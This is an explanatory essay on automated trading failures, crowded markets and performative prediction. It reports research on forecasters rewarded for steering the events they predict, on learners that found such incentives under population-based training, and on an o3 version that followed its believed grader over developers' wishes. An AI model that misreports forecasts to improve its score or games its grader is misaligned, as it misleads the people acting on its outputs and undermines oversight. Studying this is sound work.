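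One control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. At 5% it would have suspended more, but only after their prices had moved that far.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. BaFin, the German regulator, also fined the group's German company almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Within two weeks, Citigroup had lowered the hard limit for each stock to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5% and introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. The basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion error, but not a mistaken basket of $3 billion, twice what Citigroup sold that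 morning.

### Who noticed, and when

The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, so another desk took over at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket. Within seconds of the basket's arrival, the monitoring system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all visibly linked to the same trader. The covering desk didn't pass them on. Its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling.

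A second team was monitoring the firm for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the trader had already fixed the problem, and waited four hours before following up. At 9:07 the trader had checked the desk's overall position, expecting a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, and found a bet of $800 million on falling prices that was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

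The exchanges noticed the fall quickly but struggled to reach anyone who could explain it. The person Citigroup had registered as head of trading no longer held that job. Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges learned the cause about an hour after the cancellation, and only because they asked. Three hours later, Citigroup applied to have trades cancelled. According to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022), Nasdaq's review found no reason to cancel them. The owner of a forecasting system may be unable to reverse its mistaken trades, even though a mistaken forecast can be withdrawn.

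### Four questions for both cases

The same four questions apply to any system that acts:

| | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system see? | The incoming orders, but not that earlier trades had already completed them | The size of each order, but not that the trader had intended to sell only $58 million in total |
| What did the firm allow it to do? | Send any number of child orders, with no automatic limit on the firm's total position | Sell up to $2 billion of each stock, with no hard limit on the whole basket |
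| Who could stop it? | Technology staff, who had no instructions on when to disconnect it | The trader, with two monitoring teams that should have raised the alarm, and automatic controls on single stocks |
| How long did that take? | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |

At both firms, the information existed but didn't reach the program or person that needed it. Knight's systems had recorded the completed orders, and Citigroup's had produced hundreds of alerts. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Such a test could have revealed where information failed to pass between systems.

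Citigroup's automatic controls help explain why it lost about a tenth as much as Knight. But controls can also fail unnoticed. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the router sent more than a million child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because the disabled check was supposed to trigger it. The exchange noticed first, and Citigroup stopped the orders 18 minutes later.

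### Adding a forecaster

Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm did not forecast prices or learn from their trades, but a forecaster could have made either error worse. Suppose a model buys shares when their price is rising, and its router keeps buying after each order is complete. The extra purchases push up the price, so the model sends more orders, which the router also repeats. If the owner later retrains the model on that day's prices, the model will learn from movements that the faulty router caused.

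The owner can interrupt this loop by independently counting what the system has bought and automatically limiting the total just before orders reach the exchange. Such a limit works whether the forecast, the decision rule or the router is at fault, so it would have worked at Knight without anyone understanding Power Peg.

Replacing Citigroup's trader with an acting forecaster would remove the risk of a typing error, although software can confuse units with dollars too. It would also remove the person who stopped the sale, who knew what the position should have been and recognised that $800 million in the wrong direction was a mistake. A firm that automates the decision needs another way to compare its intended position with its actual one.

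Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm followed fixed rules, so they couldn't look for a way around a control. The two incidents therefore provide no evidence about how a learning system would respond to limits. A system rewarded for completing large trades might learn to split a basket into several smaller ones, each below the limit.

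## Many forecasters acting alike

Knight and Citigroup each lost money through a mistake inside the firm. Firms can also fail together while all their systems work as intended, if they hold the same shares and have to sell them at the same time. Funds may crowd into the same shares because they buy on the same signal, or because they train their models on the same data and independently find the same patterns. Even funds with different forecasts can sell together if they follow the same rules for limiting risk.

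### How one fund's loss becomes another's

Suppose two funds each invest $20 million of their own money and $80 million of borrowed money in the same shares. Their lenders let each fund hold shares worth up to five times its own money. For simplicity, assume that each $10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%.

1. **Loss.** Fund A loses $2 million on a separate bet on mortgages, which leaves it with $18 million of its own.
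2. **Forced sale.** It may now hold only $90 million of shares, so it sells $10 million.
3. **Price fall.** The sale lowers the price by 0.5%.
4. **Loss for the other holder.** Fund B loses $0.5 million, so it may hold only $97.5 million of shares. It still has $99.5 million, so it sells $2 million.

Fund A has also lost money on its remaining shares and must sell another $1.8 million. The new sales lower the price by a further 0.19%, which forces both funds to sell again. When the selling stops, the price has fallen by a total of 0.8%. Fund B has lost about $0.8 million, or 4% of its own money, although it owned no mortgages and its forecast for the shares may have been right.

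Each 1% fall in the price makes a fund sell about 4% of its shares. If five such funds held the shares instead of two, the same mortgage loss would lower the price by about 4.4%. If Fund B had not borrowed, it would not have had to sell. Fund B needed to know who else owned the shares and how much they had borrowed. A better forecast of the companies' profits would not have protected it.

### Risk created inside the market

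In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish between shocks that come from outside a system and those that the system generates and amplifies, which they call endogenous risk. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that wobbled violently on its opening day in June 2000. People sway slightly as they walk, but in a crowd the sideways pushes normally cancel out. When the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further. Engineers later found that the movement grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but increased sharply with ten more.

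Danielsson and Shin argue that a market is more like poker, where the result depends on what the other players do, than like roulette, where past spins show the odds. Conventional risk models treat it like roulette. People may therefore learn little about a crisis from a long record of calm markets. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes market risk as a fixed point, like a forecast that comes true once people react to it. Traders act on the risk they perceive, and in equilibrium their actions produce that level of risk.

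Portfolio insurance, the strategy of selling as prices fall, shows how a shared rule can create such risk. In a simple version, a fund with $100 million wants to keep at least $80 million, so it puts three times the difference, or $60 million, into shares. If share prices fall by 10%, it loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. Three times that is $42 million, so the fund sells $12 million of its remaining $54 million in shares. The rule protects a single fund if others will buy at close to the current price.

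In October 1987, funds worth about $100 billion, or 3% of the US stock market, followed formal programmes of this type. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. The programmes called for about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, and many traded just once a day. They still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday, the day of the crash. The rule alone made these funds sell together, even if they disagreed about individual companies.

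Regulators' rules can have the same problem. In summer 2002, the UK's financial regulator relaxed a solvency test for life insurers so that falling share prices would not force them to sell. Danielsson and Shin accept that such feedback should be small when the traders following a rule are small relative to the market, or when active traders hold diverse positions.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. Many of them balanced the shares they owned with an equal value of shares they had sold short, which means they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. A rise or fall in the whole market should largely not affect such a fund. The US market rose slightly on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began.

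Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The position in share i is

w = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is that share's return the day before, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares. If the average share rose by 1%, the strategy bets twice as much against a share that rose by 3% as against one that rose by 2%. It profits when price movements reverse and loses when they continue, as they do when somebody steadily sells a large portfolio. Its losses can therefore help to reveal such a sale.

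| Date | Return without extra borrowing | Return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With 8:1 leverage, the shares a fund owns and those it has sold short are together worth eight times its own money. A fund that kept its leverage unchanged would have lost about 7% over the four days, based on compounding the returns in the last column. A fund whose cautious manager halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 16%, because it missed half of Friday's rebound.

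Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly sold off a portfolio of this type, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgage debt. That lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which spread the losses further. They probably held many of the same positions because their models searched the same historical data and many managers used the same commercial risk software.

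The rebound is the best evidence for this account, because bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. The simulated losses were also heaviest among some groups of mid-sized companies, where such funds can make good profits without excessive trading costs. But Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' or their brokers' records, so they couldn't identify a seller or show that one fund's sales caused another's. Their simulation shows only that prices moved as they would have in a forced sale, and they call their hypotheses tentative.

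In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They also simulated a market-making strategy, which lost money that week but was profitable before and after it, and infer from this that many market makers began withdrawing on 8 August. They date the largest unwinding to the morning of Monday 6 August, a day before the losses in the table. They describe their conclusions as conjectures.

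### Fading signals and rising debt

The simulated strategy came from research published in 1990, and it became much less profitable as more money went into similar strategies. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, among other causes, so publication may explain only part of it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied many published signals and found that they generally earned less after publication. In Schmitt's example, crowding caused the better forecaster to perform worse than the other.

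As the signal faded, many funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what it could have earned at 2:1 in 1998. More borrowing makes forced sales larger. If the lenders in the two-fund example had allowed holdings of nine times a fund's own money instead of five, each 1% fall in price would have forced twice as many sales.

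The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default on its bonds caused severe losses at hedge funds that traded debt. Khandani and Lo suggest that funds using such strategies then managed less money and borrowed less, and that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in this way. A single comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

### A simulation of AI advisers

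AI advisers could bring similar crowding to ordinary savers. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates an "agentic wealth layer" of automated agents that manage clients' savings using AI models from a few companies. Each day, the agents form views about 20 large US companies, check their clients' risk and trade. Half of them reduce their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after the client has lost 15%. Their orders move prices roughly according to the square-root rule. Underlying price movements come from reshuffled stretches of real returns from 1990 to 2022.

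In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market and one company's model serves 80.5% of clients, which was the leading company's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would be as diverse as the whole group:

N = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that is specific to each client, set at 0.4. Of the rest, c is the share common to all companies' models, which Kohli sets at 0.48 based on experiments with language-model traders. H is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, which is 0.66. The result is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even an unlimited number of small companies would raise it only to 3.5.

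But making the agents' views more diverse did not reduce market-wide falls. Kohli measured the fall in the market that the agents' own trading caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as advisers with the same views that reviewed each client once a month. Kohli then tested several remedies:

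| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten AI companies with equal shares | No measurable change |
| More personal views (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' combined daily trading in times of heavy trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| The cap, the slower trading and the varied settings together | −63% |

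The combination did not leave clients measurably worse off. Varying the settings worked best when the agents' rule reacted to volatility, and slower trading worked best when it reacted to losses.

Kohli explains that agents mostly act on their views by moving money from one company to another. If thousands of agents prefer the same company, they buy its shares and sell others, so the market as a whole changes little. The automatic risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once.

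Variety among models helps against a mistake that only one of them makes, even if it does little about sales that risk rules trigger. When Kohli made every company's model too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there were many companies or few. When the error affected only one company's model, the market fell by 1.05% if that company served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

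The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and Kohli had to assume what share of the market they would manage. Chance also affects the size of the falls. The main version produced a fall of 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, so the percentage changes are more informative than the levels. Kohli finds that falls are normally self-limiting, because each further sale moves the price by less. But when market makers withdrew more strongly under stress, prices collapsed in one of three runs without the remedies and in none of the three with them.

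### A model with feedback and lost skill

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach a more favourable conclusion about diverse views. They combine three ways in which AI could make markets more fragile. AI traders receive signals with a shared error, prices affect the underlying value of what they trade, and human analysts lose skill as firms rely on AI. They measure the strength of the loop as

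r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, β is the strength of the feedback and λ′ is the price impact of trading. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). If β is zero, r is zero and there is no amplification, however similar the signals are. The loss of human skill makes the process hard to reverse, because firms that want to stop using AI no longer have good analysts to replace it.

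Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. A β of 0.28 means an asset's underlying value moves 28% of the way towards its price in each period. This can happen, for instance, because a company with a falling share price has to pay more to borrow. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger than without AI. A 10% loss would become 11.8–15.4%.

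Meng and Chen also examined the quarterly reports that large US investment managers must file. The average similarity between managers' portfolios, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022. This is a small increase from a low level, and index-tracking funds could have caused some of it. Meng and Chen tried to isolate the effect of AI using several statistical methods, but they describe the causal evidence as only suggestive. Quarterly holdings also can't show whether funds sell together within minutes. The paper's figures on minute-by-minute trading in past crashes come from the model, not market records.

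The estimate of β is especially uncertain. Meng and Chen derived it from how long gaps between prices and estimated values last, but these gaps can also last because investors learn slowly. In their simulation, the share of institutions using AI rose from 10% to only 40.5%. That is well below the 70% they estimate for real markets and the near-universal adoption their theory predicts under strong career pressure.

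The role of price impact is harder to defend. Because λ′ is in the denominator, the loop becomes stronger when orders move prices less. The opposite happens in the two-fund example and in Kohli's model. Meng and Chen describe a fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, although low impact normally means a deep market. Their claim that r rises faster than the use of AI depends on λ′.

Meng and Chen calculate that reducing the correlation between signals from 0.7 to 0.3 would lower the amplification factor from 1.52 to 1.08, once the use of AI adjusts. Kohli found no such benefit from varying the companies that supply the AI models. One reason for the difference is that Meng and Chen's market has a single asset, so a shared error must push the whole market up or down, whereas Kohli's agents can sell one company's shares and buy another's. Which market is more realistic depends on whether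 AI systems tend to agree about individual companies or about when to leave the market.

### Traders who buy when others must sell

Faster and more varied traders could also stop a spiral. In the two-fund example, an investor who bought $3.8 million of shares after the first fall would have absorbed all the sales it triggered, and the price would have fallen no further. AI could help such buyers notice sooner when a price has fallen for no good reason. Meng and Chen accept that AI can improve prices when models differ and feedback is weak. When they simulated a rule that slowed some traders, extreme losses grew, because fast traders withdrew and slow ones couldn't replace them.

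Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy normally steadies prices, since it buys what others are selling. They suggest that the growth of such trading may help explain why US share prices became less volatile in the decade before 2007. They also think new investors may have helped cause the rebound on 10 August by buying shares that had become too cheap. A seller can encourage such buyers by announcing a large sale in advance, which signals that the seller isn't acting on secret bad news.

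Kohli simulated past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market and found that the agents' effect depended on how quickly the market fell. In the slow decline of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the market bottomed, which made the total fall about 1.5 percentage points smaller. In the rapid crash of 2020, they made the total fall 8.6 points larger. The simulation has no arbitrageurs who anticipate the agents' sales. Kohli notes that such traders could reduce the falls, but could also make money by selling first.

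Varied forecasts are not enough to stop a fall in prices if the traders who want to buy have borrowed from the same lenders or follow the same loss limits. In August 2007, many of the funds that would normally have bought the falling shares had lost so much money that they were selling too.

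## Why a forecaster may be rewarded for influencing outcomes

The funds that sold together in August 2007 lost money because their combined orders moved prices. A forecaster graded on accuracy, by contrast, can gain from influencing the outcome it predicts. Once people act on its forecasts, the standard scoring methods reward that influence, even if the forecaster's owner never meant them to.

### The Brier score

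The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of p then has a loss of (p − y)², so a forecast of 70% loses 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the randomness of the event, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A passive forecast can't change q, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and the best forecast is p = q. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, while one of 50% has 0.25.

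A scoring rule that makes honesty optimal in this way is called proper. The proof assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event, as John McCarthy stated in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025).

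### When misreporting pays

Suppose people react to a forecast of p in such a way that the event's probability becomes 0.3 + 0.25p. A forecast of 40% is self-consistent, because it leads to a probability of exactly 40%. It is not the forecast with the lowest loss:

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Error | Randomness | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 38.75% | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
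| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 45% | 41.25% | 0.00141 | 0.24234 | 0.24375 |

The best available forecast is 35%, even though it is wrong by 3.75 percentage points. It makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. The net reduction is only about 0.5% of the loss, but the forecaster can get it every time.

The coin forecaster described earlier gained by overstating the chance of heads, because its coin already favoured heads. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found the same pattern whenever outcomes drift towards the forecast. The forecaster does best by understating probabilities below 50% and overstating those above it. The pattern reverses if extreme forecasts push outcomes back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Chan proved that in both cases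 no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast optimal, unless the true probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%.

The reward for influence can be much larger when several forecasts would each be accurate if issued. Suppose that forecasts of 50% and 95% are both self-consistent in this way. The first has an expected loss of 0.25 and the second 0.0475, so a forecaster could honestly give either but would score far better by giving 95%, which makes the outcome more predictable. The score is the same whether the event is a successful harvest or a bank failure.

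Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether depositors will rush to empty a bank. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, although the bank probably survives after the first and fails after the second. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from a forecast of 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, with a loss of 0.078. If the newspaper grades its system on accuracy alone, the system therefore gets its best grade by forecasting that a run is certain.

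### Limits on better scoring

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it equals the probability that follows it, and optimal if it earns the best expected score once the reaction is included. They asked how far apart the two can be. Write f(p) for the resulting probability and f′(p) for the forecaster's influence, meaning how many points the outcome moves for each extra point in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, an optimal forecast strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

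p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

In the first example, the misreport is 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.5), or −3.75 points. Since p is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the misreport can't exceed half the influence, which is 12.5 points here. For other scoring rules, the limit depends on how steeply an honest forecaster's expected score changes with the probability, and on how curved that relationship is.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that optimal forecasts are usually dishonest. For any strictly proper rule, they construct a reaction that has a single self-consistent forecast and weakens the forecaster's influence, yet makes another forecast optimal. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast between 0% and 100% has zero probability of being honest, because honesty would require either the influence or the slope of the expected score to be exactly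 zero at that point.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the misreport as small as the owner likes, but it must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Such a rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and a model trained on it might predict poorly near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small misreport, and the unavoidable misreport grows with the forecaster's influence.

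The researchers then simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the optimal forecast's five probabilities and the resulting ones was 0.10 on average. The simulation shows that large misreports can occur without a contrived reaction, but because the reactions were invented, it doesn't show how common such misreports are in practice.

Boeken and colleagues suggest correcting the score directly. The reward for influence comes from the randomness term, so they estimate that term from the outcomes and subtract it. In the first example, the honest forecast of 40% then has an expected loss of zero, and the 35% forecast has an expected loss of 0.0014. The forecasts of 50% and 95% both score zero, which removes the preference for the predictable world. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so the method is better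 suited to a lender that makes thousands of similar predictions than to a newspaper predicting the fate of one bank.

Chan proposes paying a flat fee and imposing a penalty when an audit finds a misreport. This makes honesty optimal if the expected penalty rises with the report's distance from the truth, but the auditor must be able to judge what the truth was. Chan also doubts that the idea extends to algorithms, since it is unclear how to penalize a program for failing an audit.

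### Hypotheses from a short story

These results describe which forecasts would earn the best score, but a system may never find those forecasts. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about what could happen if a system did. In the story, the Predict-O-Matic is built only to predict accurately, and the characters gradually think of ways it could go wrong.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* sorts the story's ideas into several hypotheses. The system's forecasts might be self-fulfilling, or it might push the world towards dull and predictable outcomes, including a permanent tyranny. Part of the network might learn to plan strategically, and training might keep that part because its useful predictions outweigh the errors it introduces for its own purposes. Prediction markets create the opposite danger, because someone who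 can cause an unlikely event could bet on it cheaply and then make it happen.

The post's examples mostly involve people. In one, an unknown polling company published a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the poll was mainly a prank but partly an attempt to move the market. The company said in a statement that its purpose was not to move markets. The case shows that a false forecast can move a price, but it isn't evidence about whether training would lead a machine to publish one.

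### Which learners found the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Their tests are so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

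In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the first number easier to predict in the next. A system passes if it keeps predicting zero.

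Ordinary gradient descent passed, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, not to make the next round easier. With the same measure of error, systems often failed under population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their learning settings. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 soon faces an easier task, gets better results and is copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

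The second test is a game a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the system to maximize only the current round's points, so it should never cooperate. A simple reinforcement learning method passed, and population-based training again often failed. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, failed in three of five runs even without population-based training, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before too, and it credited the current move with points the previous move had earned.

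Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a weak predictor may look safe because it isn't good enough to exploit its influence.

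Firms can select forecasters in the same way without calling it training. Suppose a fund gives 20 forecasters their own trading accounts, grades each on the accuracy of its price forecasts, and replaces the worst four every month with copies of the best four. Even if every forecaster learns only from old data, the monthly selection favours those whose orders happen to push prices towards their forecasts.

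As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner got the easier round. This reduced failures in the two simple tests almost to the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations, but it didn't work for the news service. It would also be hard for a fund to do, because there is only one market price to forecast.

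### Language models and their graders

The language models that now rival professional forecasters are far larger than the 2020 systems, but there seems to be no published test of whether they steer the events they forecast. The nearest evidence is a study of a different behaviour by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which examined whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else.

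Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other claimed that the grader rewards honesty and that the leaders prefer finishing the task. In a coding exercise where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, the version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. For the version from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

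This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. It is not evidence about forecasting, because the model made no predictions and had no outside event to influence. In a similar experiment on forecasting, one copy of the model could believe that people would act on its forecasts, and another that nobody would see them. Their forecasts could differ even if both were honest, because people's reactions change the probability of the event. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the first copy's forecasts were wrong in the direction that improves its score.

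### Scoring forecasts that nobody sees

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose removing any reward for influence. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. In their design, an automatic system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. Influencing readers therefore cannot increase its reward, and its best answer is its prediction of what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

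One experiment trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its normal profit. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

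Such a forecast can still be what a decision-maker needs. In the earlier water example, the oracle would give the 70% chance of a shortage without a garden-watering ban, which shows the city why it needs one. A fund would learn less from such forecasts. It could remove the reward for moving the price by hiding one forecast in a hundred from its trading program and scoring only those, but the forecasts would predict the price without the fund's own purchase. The fund would also get only one training example from every hundred forecasts.

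The outcome must also unfold without being influenced by the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first may then predict how people will respond to the second. Funds with similar models constantly face this problem because one fund can hide its own forecast, but the others will still trade on theirs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only within the system's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but the result depends on how well the model represents a world without them.

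### Training without regard to influence

Another approach is to publish the forecasts but ignore their influence during training. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that treat the current outcome as fixed while improving the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. In the first example, retraining from a forecast of zero gives 30%, then 37.5%, then 39.4%, approaching the honest 40%. It does not settle at 35%, because it never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would produce.

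Retraining doesn't favor predictable worlds, but it still has to end in one of them. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50% leads down to 10%, and retraining from 70% leads up to 90%. The starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Retraining is safer than using a system that seeks the best score, but it doesn't protect the depositors.

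Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is designed around this principle. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting the effects of an action and choosing a prediction because of the effects it would have. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data that separates facts from claims, so that "someone said the bank is safe" is not recorded as "the bank is safe". Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that neither the training signal nor the choice between candidate Predictors may depend on what happens after deployment. Separate code handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of specified harms too much.

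The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't push it to do this. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper lists requirements for processing the data but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. It also allows people to put the Predictor inside a system that acts. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

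A trading firm would find it hard to accept the ban on selecting by results. Keeping the forecasters that did best last month is ordinary management, but it means that which forecasters are kept depends on the consequences of deploying them. By Bengio and colleagues' standard, the fund with 20 forecasters violates the ban even if it trains each one perfectly.

### The objection that useful forecasts are acted on

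An owner usually pays for a forecast to act on it, so a forecaster with no influence may be useless. The original Scientist AI proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), accepts that even an oracle's answers affect the world through its users' decisions. Its remedy, like the others, is meant to remove the forecaster's reward for influence, but not the influence itself.

Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can avoid part of the difficulty. In the water example, where no single forecast could be correct, the agency can still say that the chance of a shortage is 70% without a ban and 10% with one. Both figures stay correct whatever the city decides, as long as the forecast affects the event only through the ban. If residents also save water because the forecast frightens them, the 70% will be wrong.

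Conditional forecasts bring back an incentive to mislead, because nobody can check the forecast for the option not taken. Suppose one treatment succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a hospital always uses the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the better treatment a 20% chance of success and correctly gives the worse one 25%, the hospital uses the worse one, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because that treatment's outcome is easier to predict.

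The hospital could reward the forecaster for patients' recoveries instead of for accuracy. The forecaster would then gain by steering the hospital to the better treatment, but it might have little reason to state the exact chance of success. Alternatively, the hospital could sometimes choose a treatment at random and give more weight to scores for rarely used treatments. If it used one treatment 5% of the time, each score for that treatment would count 20 times. This would restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest about both treatments, but some patients would receive a treatment the hospital believed was worse.

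## What learning traders and language-model agents do in markets

A trading system graded on profit usually earns less when its own trades move the price. A system that learns by trial and error can find ways to reduce that cost, or even to profit from its influence. Some of these ways work only if other systems behave similarly. The best evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can see every order and rerun a trading day with one thing changed.

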